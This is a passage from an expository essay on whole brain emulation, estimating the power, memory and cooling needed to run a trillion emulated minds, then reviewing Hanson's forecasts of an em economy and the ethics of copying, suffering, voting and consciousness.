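| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second for one mind | Watts for a trillion minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 50 times humanity's present use |
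| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | Over half the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| Simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | Nearly six times that sunlight |
| Detailed electrical model | 10²² | 10²² | 1/38,000 of the Sun's output |
| Chemicals inside cells | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | About 3 per cent of the Sun's output |
| Arrangements of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | About 2,600 Suns |
| Living brains | Not applicable | 2 × 10¹³ | About humanity's present use |

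Better chips would lower these figures. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates, to within about a factor of ten, that conventional chips could eventually reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, some 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. That estimate is for four-bit numbers, and an emulation would probably need more precision. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much circuitry, which would reduce the ceiling to about 3 × 10¹⁴. A trillion minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would then need 3.4 × 10¹² watts, about a sixth of the power humanity uses, or 3.4 watts per mind, which is less than a living brain uses.

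### Storing the minds and moving the data

*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 170 trillion and finds that the wiring diagram takes up most of the memory. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits (binary digits), and recording a synapse's strength takes perhaps five more. For all the synapses, that comes to about 7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 0.9 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The post allows another 1,000 bits for each neuron's other properties, which adds about 1 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8 to 10 petabytes for spiking or electrical models and 1,000 petabytes for a model that tracks chemicals.

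At one petabyte each, a trillion minds would fill 10²⁷ bytes, about 5,000 times Sharma's figure for all the world's data in 2024. In theory, 2.2 tonnes of single-stranded DNA could store this much. Each of DNA's four bases can represent two bits, so a gram could hold about 455,000 petabytes. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski demonstrated a method that stored 215 petabytes per gram. With that method, the trillion minds would need about 4,700 tonnes of DNA. The box would need less storage if many of the minds were copies of the same person, because they could share a record of whatever wiring they still had in common.

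DNA is much too slow to read for a running mind, so it would suit only backups and paused minds. Fast memory is already harder to provide than processing. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of memory. That is enough processing for 1,740 minds at Carlsmith's figure but enough memory for only five. The gap has been widening. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips exchange data with memory has grown by a factor of 1.6.

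Moving data also takes energy. Ho and colleagues give about 5 trillionths of a joule for fetching one bit from a computer's main memory. Many brain simulations update every synapse every tenth of a millisecond. A program that read a petabyte that often would use 400 megawatts for one mind, compared with a kilowatt for the arithmetic. An "event-driven" program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives there. If the average neuron fires once a second, it would use 40 kilowatts, still 40 times as much as the arithmetic.

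The figure of 10¹⁵ watts is therefore realistic only if memory is right beside the processors, as it is in a brain, where each synapse stores its own strength. Asimov Press estimates that on present hardware even the simplest simulation of a human brain would take 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. At about a kilowatt each, they would use 20 megawatts, a million times as much as the brain. A discussion of the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency* includes a much lower estimate of a kilowatt per mind, but that is for 1,000 artificial agents sharing one brain-sized network, not for emulations of particular brains.

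### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that might contain either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it contained, leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the cell's surroundings have to gain at least as much disorder as the cell has lost, normally as heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

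*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary computers constantly erase bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, and the gate keeps no record of which pair it received. If each operation erased one bit, a trillion minds each running 10¹⁵ operations per second would need at least 2.9 megawatts, about the capacity of one wind turbine.

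Conventional chips can't get near this. According to Ho and colleagues, even a four-digit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors. Each transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to switch, because otherwise random heat would flip bits too often. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors.

The limit is lower at lower temperatures, so a computer in deep space could use less energy than one on Earth. Refrigerating a computer on Earth would not help, since the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

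*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its output to reconstruct its inputs. One such gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so applying it again undoes the change. A reversible program can work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing any information.

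A brain emulation would be awkward to run on a reversible computer. Whenever an integrate-and-fire neuron resets, the computer must either store the neuron's exact earlier voltage or erase it. Storing every voltage would eventually fill the memory. But if each mind erased a petabyte every second, the minimum power under Landauer's limit would be only about 23 megawatts for all trillion minds. The larger difficulty is the reversible hardware, which has to run slowly because it saves energy by changing its voltages gradually. Nobody has built a reversible machine on the scale of a supercomputer.

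### How large the box would be

Removing the heat would probably take much more space than housing the minds. A trillion human brains would fit in a cube just over a kilometre wide and would give off 2 × 10¹³ watts. If the heat could escape only as radiation from the cube's surface, the surface would reach about 2,700 kelvin, well above the melting point of iron.

Cooling fluids can carry heat out of the box, but the heat still has to go somewhere. With today's chips and Carlsmith's central figure, water that warmed by 40 °C would have to flow through the box at 6 million cubic metres a second, nearly thirty times the flow of the Amazon. The same 10¹⁵ watts spread over the whole Earth would be 2 watts per square metre, roughly half the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 10¹⁷ watts, the box would heat the Earth almost as much as the Sun does.

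In space, a machine can lose heat only by radiating it. A square metre of panel at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts from one side, which gives the areas in the table.

| What the box does | Watts | Area of radiating panel |
|---|---|---|
| Stores paused minds in DNA | Almost none | None to speak of; the DNA fits in a room |
| Runs at Landauer's limit, erasing 1,000 bits per operation | 3 × 10⁹ | 6 square kilometres, a small town |
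| Runs on the best possible conventional chips | 3.4 × 10¹² | 7,400 square kilometres, nearly five times Greater London |
| Runs as efficiently as living brains | 2 × 10¹³ | 44,000 square kilometres, about the size of Denmark |
| Runs on today's chips | 10¹⁵ | 2.2 million square kilometres, about the size of Saudi Arabia |
| Runs detailed electrical models on today's chips | 10²² | 43,000 times the Earth's surface |

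Apart from the living brains and the last row, the figures for the running boxes are based on 10¹⁵ operations a second for each mind and don't include fetching data. The last box would have to be a swarm of machines around the Sun, since that much sunlight doesn't reach the Earth.

A trillion minds could run in an actual room if they ran slowly. Suppose the room's cooling system can remove one megawatt of heat, which leaves each mind a millionth of a watt. At Landauer's limit, with 1,000 bits erased per operation, each would run about 2,900 times slower than a living person, so a day of experience would take nearly eight years. Conversely, the power that supports a trillion minds at normal speed could support a billion running a thousand times faster, with a thousandth of the memory.

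Distance also matters more when a mind runs faster. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so at normal speed the computers for one mind could be spread over a large region without delaying its signals much more than synapses already do. The computers for a mind running a million times faster would have to fit within about 30 centimetres to keep the same delay. To such a mind, the 42 milliseconds that light takes to cross the Earth would seem like almost 12 hours. Even at normal speed, people on opposite sides of a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit would wait 17 minutes for each other's messages.

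Errors are easier to manage. If one operation in 10¹⁸ went wrong, the box would make a billion mistakes every second, but each mind would have one only about every 17 minutes. Most would have no noticeable effect amid the neurons' own noise, but mistakes in stored wiring would add up over centuries. Server memory commonly adds eight bits to every 64 so that the computer can find and correct a single wrong bit. Similar protection would increase the storage needed by about an eighth. Correcting errors would produce some heat even in a reversible computer, because it would have to erase its record of each error.

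### Populations around many stars

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the local supercluster of galaxies, which he took to contain 10¹³ stars. He assumed that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a mind needs at most 10¹⁷. On these assumptions, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. He estimated 10²³ for biological humans, assuming ten billion per star.

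The figure of 10⁴² comes from Robert Bradbury, who proposed the "Matrioshka brain", a set of computing shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on waste heat from the shell inside it. The outermost shell still has to radiate the star's entire output, and to do so at 27 °C around the Sun, it would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

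The Sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Bostrom's assumption requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is 2,600 times the efficiency Sharma gives for current hardware, but only about half of Ho and colleagues' ceiling for four-digit operations. Sharma calculates that today's efficiency would allow 3.8 × 10²² "brain-equivalents" per star, at 10¹⁶ operations each. Bostrom's figure is 10²⁵. Sharma uses the unit for comparison and does not claim that this much computing would make a mind. He calls anything beyond the energy of a single planet "a thought experiment".

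Bostrom's estimate depends on turning a planet's worth of matter into computers around each star, which nobody knows how to do. It is less sensitive to how much detail a mind needs. If each mind needed 10²² operations a second, the supercluster's population would fall from 10³⁸ to 10³³, and a single star could still run 10²⁰ minds, a hundred million times as many as in Wolfram's box.

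## How copied minds might live together, and whether that future is worth wanting

Physics would allow a trillion minds to run at once, but how they would live depends on who may make copies, who pays for the computers, and what the copies want.

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that people will learn to make brain emulations, which he calls "ems", cheaply, perhaps within a century, but won't understand brains well enough to redesign them. He also assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will still be less than halfway to human ability. He applies ordinary economics to a world in which workers can copy themselves.

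### How copying lowers wages

It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a new human worker. An em copied into a new computer starts with all the skills of the original, so the supply of any skill can grow as fast as factories make hardware. Hanson had already explained what this would do to wages in an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the example of an emulated contract lawyer:

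1. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her.
2. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living.
3. The copy repays the cost of her hardware out of her wages.
4. She also competes with the existing lawyers, which lowers their pay slightly.
5. If the wage is still above the lowest she would accept, another copy is worth making.

Most lawyers might refuse to make copies. That would hardly matter, because a few who agreed could supply the whole market.

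Hanson told Gizmodo where the fall would stop. With many copies competing, the wage for a job approaches

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *m*

where *h* is the cost of running an em's hardware, *T* is the cost of training one em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *m* is the extra pay needed to attract a second productive em to compete for the job.

Suppose that 1,000 human lawyers each earn £100,000 a year, and that quadrupling the number of lawyers halves the wage. Hardware costs £2,000 a year per em, training costs £100,000 a year in total, and *m* is £500.

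| Emulated lawyers | All lawyers | Yearly wage | Hardware and training per em |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | £100,000 | None yet |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | £50,000 | £2,033 |
| 15,000 | 16,000 | £25,000 | £2,007 |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | £10,000 | £2,001 |
| 1,599,000 | 1,600,000 | £2,500 | £2,000 |

Copying stops when the wage falls to about £2,500 a year. A human who needs £15,000 a year to live on would have to find another income once there were more than about 44,000 lawyers. Total pay, however, rises from £100 million to £4 billion. That increase depends on the assumed demand for lawyers. If quadrupling their number cut the wage to a quarter, 40,000 lawyers would bring it down to £2,500, and total pay would not rise. The final wage would be almost the same in both cases because it depends on what a copy costs.

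In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. Most pay would go to 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Humans could no longer earn a living, but those who owned shares or land would quickly get rich as the economy grew. People with no property would have to rely on charity or taxes. Hanson's 1994 essay recommends taxing copies rather than banning them.

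### Fast minds and short lives

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so a year of experience costs about the same at any speed in that range. His typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, ems must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. In his scenario, the economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar.

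Copies called "spurs" would do most of the work, each starting at the beginning of a working day and ending or retiring when it is over. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes an em surgeon who has one good night's sleep. The hospital saves his state when he wakes, runs a copy until it gets tired, deletes it, and starts another from the same saved state, so he never needs to sleep again. An employer could also give one em a holiday every day and make a thousand working copies of her each morning. Each copy would remember a life of constant leisure and be willing to put in one hard day.

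Retirement could be equally strange. In Alexander's example, running at human speed costs $100 a year and an em has saved $10. Invested at 1 per cent, this earns 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. The em would experience about one week every twenty years. If a war destroyed the data centre a few years later, the em would have experienced only a day or two of retirement.

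According to Hanson, ems would see the end of a spur as choosing to forget part of their lives, rather than as death. The earlier discussion of backups gave reasons to doubt that they would be right. But people who held this belief would agree to more copying, so the belief could become nearly universal whether or not it was true.

### Disputes about the forecast

Hanson's scenario requires emulation to arrive well before other forms of human-level AI. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he estimated that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to match people in a typical area. If ems arrived halfway through that period, the economy would double about ten more times before ordinary AI matched people. Those doublings might take only ten months, but fast ems would experience that time as at least a thousand years.

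Some readers objected that a million brilliant ems, each running a million times faster than a human, would finish the job almost at once. Hanson answered that such a team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously first. He also cited evidence that research progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would make progress only ten times as fast.

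Events have gone against his starting assumption. Wolfram observed in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) that writing an original essay had seemed like something only humans could do until ChatGPT appeared a few months earlier. AI systems have improved greatly since, but nobody has emulated a worm.

If AI comes first, the argument about wages applies to ems as well. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can collapse even before machines can do every task. Once labour is no longer scarce relative to capital, a worker earns only as much as the capital that could do the same work. Suppose a program could do the emulated lawyer's job with a tenth of the computing power she needs. The wage would fall to a few hundred pounds, too little to cover the £2,000 cost of her hardware. Emulated people would then exist only if they had other income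 or if someone wanted to run them for reasons other than their work.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, also rejects the idea that the economy could double every month. He expects planning rules and shortages of land and natural resources to slow it down. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that standard models predict much faster growth when factories can make substitutes for workers, and that growth rates have jumped more than fiftyfold twice before, though two cases are not much evidence for a third. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, after 13 doublings humanity would be using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Monthly doubling could therefore last little more than a year without a big improvement in energy efficiency or a move into space.

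Caplan's other main objection concerns which people employers would copy. In a 2016 Econlib post, he asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who never complain. He expects these ems to be slaves, because most people would not see them as human. In another Econlib post, he predicted that people would treat them worse than animals and more like video game characters.

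Hanson replies that slavery has been rare in history and that docile or frightened workers are not especially productive in modern jobs. Caplan offers Soviet nuclear scientists as a counterexample. Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be murdered.

He adds that a slave owner has little to gain when wages are close to the cost of hardware. In the worked example, an owner who gave each lawyer nothing beyond her hardware would save £500 a year per copy. But across 1.6 million copies that is £800 million a year, a considerable temptation. The historical evidence about forced labour also comes from people whom nobody could edit or restore to an earlier state when they resisted.

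Alexander fears a different outcome, in which competition gradually removes everything except work from ems' minds. Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes his prediction that employers would drug and alter ems until they no longer fell in love. Hanson responds that rest, wandering thoughts and friendships make people better at their jobs. This is plausible as long as engineers can make only small changes to a mind, as he assumes. But those benefits would protect ems much less if engineers learned to remove friendship while keeping its useful effects.

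### Who controls the hardware

An em who can't pay for her hardware loses more than an evicted tenant does, because she stops running. A law could require the hardware's owner to store her instead of deleting her. Storing her would cost much less than running her, but she would still need somebody to start her again.

Ems could be copied against their will, a danger no biological person has faced. In a 1994 essay, Hanson warns that pirates who stole one copy of an em could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. The original might never find out, and the torture need not leave physical evidence. He suggests that ems might protect themselves with encryption or with artificial skulls that destroy their contents when someone breaks in. Governments could also inspect large computers for stolen minds, but inspectors who could look inside every computer would have great power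 over everyone living in one.

Tampering can be subtler than rewriting a memory. Suppose an em has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to a bad contract each time an employer asks. If she refuses, the employer restores her to the moment before the question, so she doesn't remember refusing, and tries again with different wording. The chance that she agrees within 300 attempts is 95 per cent. Her signature would therefore mean little unless a court could check how many times the employer had asked.

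Humans might need protection too. After a public debate in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied that he had meant "at most" 30 per cent. His 1994 essay argues that it is safest to let emulated people live, trade and work among ordinary people, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Integration would give ems more to lose from a war, though it is unclear how closely minds running a thousand times faster could share a society with humans.

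### Votes for copies

A rule that gave every copy an equal vote would be easy to exploit. In a town of 10,000 voters, a candidate who made 10,001 copies of himself could win any election. At £2,000 a year for each copy's hardware, running them all for polling day alone would cost about £55,000.

Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed could work, though officials would have to monitor ems closely. A copy running at half speed would get half a vote, so dividing the same hardware among more copies would gain nothing. Renting more hardware would still buy more votes. Each original person could instead get one vote for all their copies to share, but two copies would then have half a vote each, even if they had lived apart for 200 years and disagreed about everything. Any waiting period before new copies could vote would have to be set in calendar time, since a typical em would live through 18 years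 in less than a week.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this kind of conflict in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Democracies let people have as many children as they like and give each child a vote at adulthood. This works because human populations grow slowly and children form their own opinions. A society of copies might have to restrict either the right to reproduce or the right to an equal vote.

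### Suffering, and the first animals

In a box of a trillion minds, even rare failures would harm many people. If one mind in a million were miserable, that would be a million miserable people. Speed makes neglect more dangerous too. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would spend five and a half years in solitary confinement if a technician mistakenly left her alone over a weekend.

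Some of the worst suffering might come before any emulation succeeded. In a 1994 essay, Hanson predicted that early versions with faulty hormones or emotions would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Researchers would begin with animals, and a model of a mouse might need thousands of trials with different settings. Ten thousand one-minute trials would add up to about a week of possible distress, and a model without a working body might be unable to show that anything was wrong.

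In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes that researchers assume any emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. For example, they might block pain inside the simulation during a procedure that would require an anaesthetic in a living mouse. This rule would let research proceed without an agreed theory of consciousness. It is harder to apply to a damaged or partial emulation, which might suffer in ways that no healthy mouse does. Blocking signals from the simulated body might not prevent pain, since amputees can feel pain in missing limbs. Emulations could spare living animals from experiments, so stopping the research would not necessarily reduce suffering.

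### Purpose after scarcity

Hanson's ems have very little leisure, whereas Wolfram worries about people who have nothing else. In the 2016 conversation where he described the box, he said that many human purposes come from scarcity, including our limited lifespans. He expects this scarcity to disappear. Each soul would then, from our point of view, be "playing video games basically forever", and he asked what the endpoint would be.

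The two futures could not easily exist in the same box. If anyone may make copies, the population can grow until hardware becomes scarce, however much there was at first. Wolfram's puzzle arises only if something limits copying, so that each person has far more computing than they need. Hanson thinks strong global regulation could limit copying, but only with extensive surveillance.

Wolfram offers several partial answers. One is that purposes change with circumstances. Someone from a thousand years ago, for example, would have thought it crazy to spend an hour walking on a treadmill. He also suggests, as one of his "more bizarre hypotheses", that people without pressing needs might study records of our time to see what humans chose to do when resources were scarce, much as people today look to ancient religions for guidance.

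By 2023 he was relying more on computational irreducibility. Many processes have no shortcut for predicting their outcome, so unexpected things would keep happening that existing automation did not cover. No computer could pursue the endless possible discoveries, so people would still have to choose among them. Some things would also remain scarce, since only one person can be the first to do something.

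Irreducibility guarantees a supply of new facts, but they might not interest anyone. For example, the next million rows of rule 30 would be new, but hardly anyone would want to read them. Wolfram accepts that the activities of "disembodied souls" might make no sense to us, but thinks they would make sense to the souls. He may be right, but anyone deciding whether to bring about such a future has to judge it by the values they have now.

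In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes his dread of life without work and connects it to an upbringing that valued hard work and achievement. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which machines can do everything better than people, including raising children, and a pill can replace exercise. He thinks that pleasure, rich experiences and activities done for their own sake would still be valuable.

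People could also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but he wants to get it there with a club, which makes his effort necessary. Other purposes depend on relationships and traditions. If a father wants his daughter to visit him, she can't send a machine in her place. These examples make playing games forever sound less empty, especially when the other players are real people. They are less help to someone who wants their work to be needed, as a doctor's is during an epidemic.

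### Whether endless life would be tedious

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that immortality would eventually become unbearable for anyone. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken a life-extending potion. She is 342 and has been physically 42 for about three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She refuses to take the potion again and dies. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience 342 years in about four months.

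Williams thought that most of us have "categorical desires", such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give us reasons to stay alive. For eternal life to be worth wanting, he argued, I must be the one living it, and it must connect with what I want now. If my character stays the same, I will eventually exhaust everything that matters to me, but if it changes enough to prevent this, that life may no longer serve the aims that made me want to survive.

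John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a mountain to prove something to yourself may be worth doing only once, but people return to music, good food and friendship throughout their lives without tiring of them if they space them out. Williams's second possibility also seems too pessimistic. A woman of sixty may care about things that would have bored her at fifteen, and few people think such changes make growing up pointless.

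Emulated people would have options that Elina lacked. A reader could delete her memory of a favourite novel and enjoy it as if for the first time. Engineers might remove the capacity for boredom. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom from the objective dullness of a life. A man altered in this way might spend ten thousand years counting tiles and find each one fascinating. Someone who now wants to live longer to write music would have no reason to hope for that future, even if the man in it was happy.

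Williams's argument is about life without end and doesn't show that eighty years is long enough. If tedium set in after a thousand years, an emulated person would still have gained more than nine centuries. Elina could also stop, and Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide. That right would have to cover her backups too, or someone else could restart her.

### Whether more minds mean more value

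Suppose the lives in the box are worth living. To compare futures, we can give each life a number for its overall welfare, where zero means the life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Future | Lives and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 10 billion humans at 80 | 0.8 trillion | 80 |
| Crowded box replaces humanity | 1 trillion ems at 2 | 2 trillion | 2 |
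| Crowded box beside humanity | 10 billion humans at 80 and 1 trillion ems at 2 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 |
| Happy box beside humanity | 10 billion humans at 80 and 1 trillion ems at 90 | 90.8 trillion | 89.9 |
| Wretched box beside humanity | 10 billion humans at 80 and 1 trillion ems at −1 | −0.2 trillion | −0.2 |

On the total view, the best future is the one with the most welfare altogether. Replacing 10 billion flourishing humans with a trillion ems whose lives were barely worth living would therefore be an improvement. Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion", though some philosophers accept it and think our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable.

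The average view avoids this result because replacing humanity with the crowded box lowers average welfare from 80 to 2. But it also implies that adding someone with a wonderful life of 79 makes the world slightly worse. Few people can accept its further implication that, if everyone alive were in agony at −100, creating more people at −50 would improve the world by raising the average.

On a person-affecting view, a future is better only if it is better for someone who will exist whichever future we choose. Adding a happy box is no improvement, because the ems would not have missed anything if they had never existed. Replacing humanity is bad because of what it does to the humans. The simplest version also gives no reason to avoid creating the wretched box. Most supporters of the view add that it is bad to create a miserable life although it is not good to create a happy one, but they have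 found this difference hard to justify.

When minds run at different speeds, their number no longer measures how much experience they have. In one calendar year, a billion ems running a thousand times faster than humans have as much experience as a trillion running at human speed. Someone who values the amount of good experience should value the two groups equally over that year, although counting minds would make the slower group a thousand times more valuable.

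Hanson thinks his future does well by the total standard, because a vast number of ems would find their lives worth living. But their testimony would be weak evidence, because on his own account lenders and employers would look for people who valued life even when it was hard, and would copy them millions of times. An em might be content because her life was good, or only because the economy had selected people who would be content with such a life.

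Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds that could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. On the total view, such minds might have a claim to nearly all resources. But the conflict with human interests could be smaller than it seems. Suppose digital minds received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Almost nothing would be lost on the total view, and if the economy had grown 100,000-fold, humans would have ten times as much as they do now. The problem would be making sure that the far more numerous digital minds kept to this division.

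### Whether identical runs count twice

Many of a trillion minds might be copies of the same person. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that making many copies from one scan would probably take fewer resources than scanning many brains. If two computers run the same emulation with the same inputs and random numbers, every thought in one also occurs in the other. Bostrom's *Quantity of Experience* (2006) asks whether there would be two experiences in such cases or only one.

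Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in identical conscious states would have two experiences rather than one. The universe may be so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere. If identical experiences counted as one, torturing someone would add no suffering to the universe, and preventing the torture would remove none, because the same agony would exist elsewhere anyway. This seems clearly wrong, so the number of times an experience occurs must matter.

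The argument is strong for suffering, but it is less obvious that a second happy run adds as much value as the first. We can agree that there are two experiences and still think a trillion identical afternoons are worth less than a trillion different ones, just as a library gains little from a second copy of every book. Still, a woman in one run couldn't tell that there was another, and it would be strange to treat her with less care because an identical woman existed elsewhere.

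Ordinary engineering could make it urgent to know whether identical copies of a mind have separate experiences. Designers sometimes have three computers perform the same calculation and take the majority answer, so that a fault in one does no harm. If they ran an emulated patient this way, her headache might occur three times. Bostrom argues that when machines share some of their parts or have unreliable ones, the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number. Most copies would avoid the problem because their different jobs and friends would soon make them different people.

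### If the minds feel nothing

If emulated brains have no experiences, the welfare of everyone in the box is zero, however happy they seem. Replacing humanity with the box would then destroy everything of value, except any value that knowledge or art might have when nobody experiences it. The loss would be easy to miss, because the emulations would still write poems and report that uploading had been a success.

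Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that emulations are conscious. Using the earlier numbers and the total view, we can compare the options by their expected welfare:

| Choice | If ems are conscious | If they are not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 0.8 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
| Crowded box replaces humanity | 2 trillion | 0 | 1 trillion |
| Crowded box beside humanity | 2.8 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 1.8 trillion |

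On this calculation, gambling all of humanity on the box would be better than building nothing if the chance that emulations are conscious were above 40 per cent. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. But even someone who accepts the calculation should prefer to keep biological people alongside the box, because that gives a higher total whether or not emulations are conscious.

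These figures assume that the ems' lives would be at least slightly good. If life in the box might be wretched, running a small trial first would be wiser than starting with a trillion minds, and the operators would need to be able to stop or improve it.

Waiting also has value if people might learn more about whether emulations feel. In his 2003 paper on populations around many stars, Bostrom estimated that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Everyone moving into a box of unfeeling machines would be that kind of catastrophe. Research might never settle whether emulations feel, but keeping a biological population would protect against a mistake even if nobody ever discovered it.

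The choice is different for a man with a month to live. If he gives up that month for a destructive scan and the copy feels nothing, he has lost a few weeks. If the copy is conscious and is still him, he may gain centuries. He could reasonably take that risk, even if it would be reckless for everyone to take it together.
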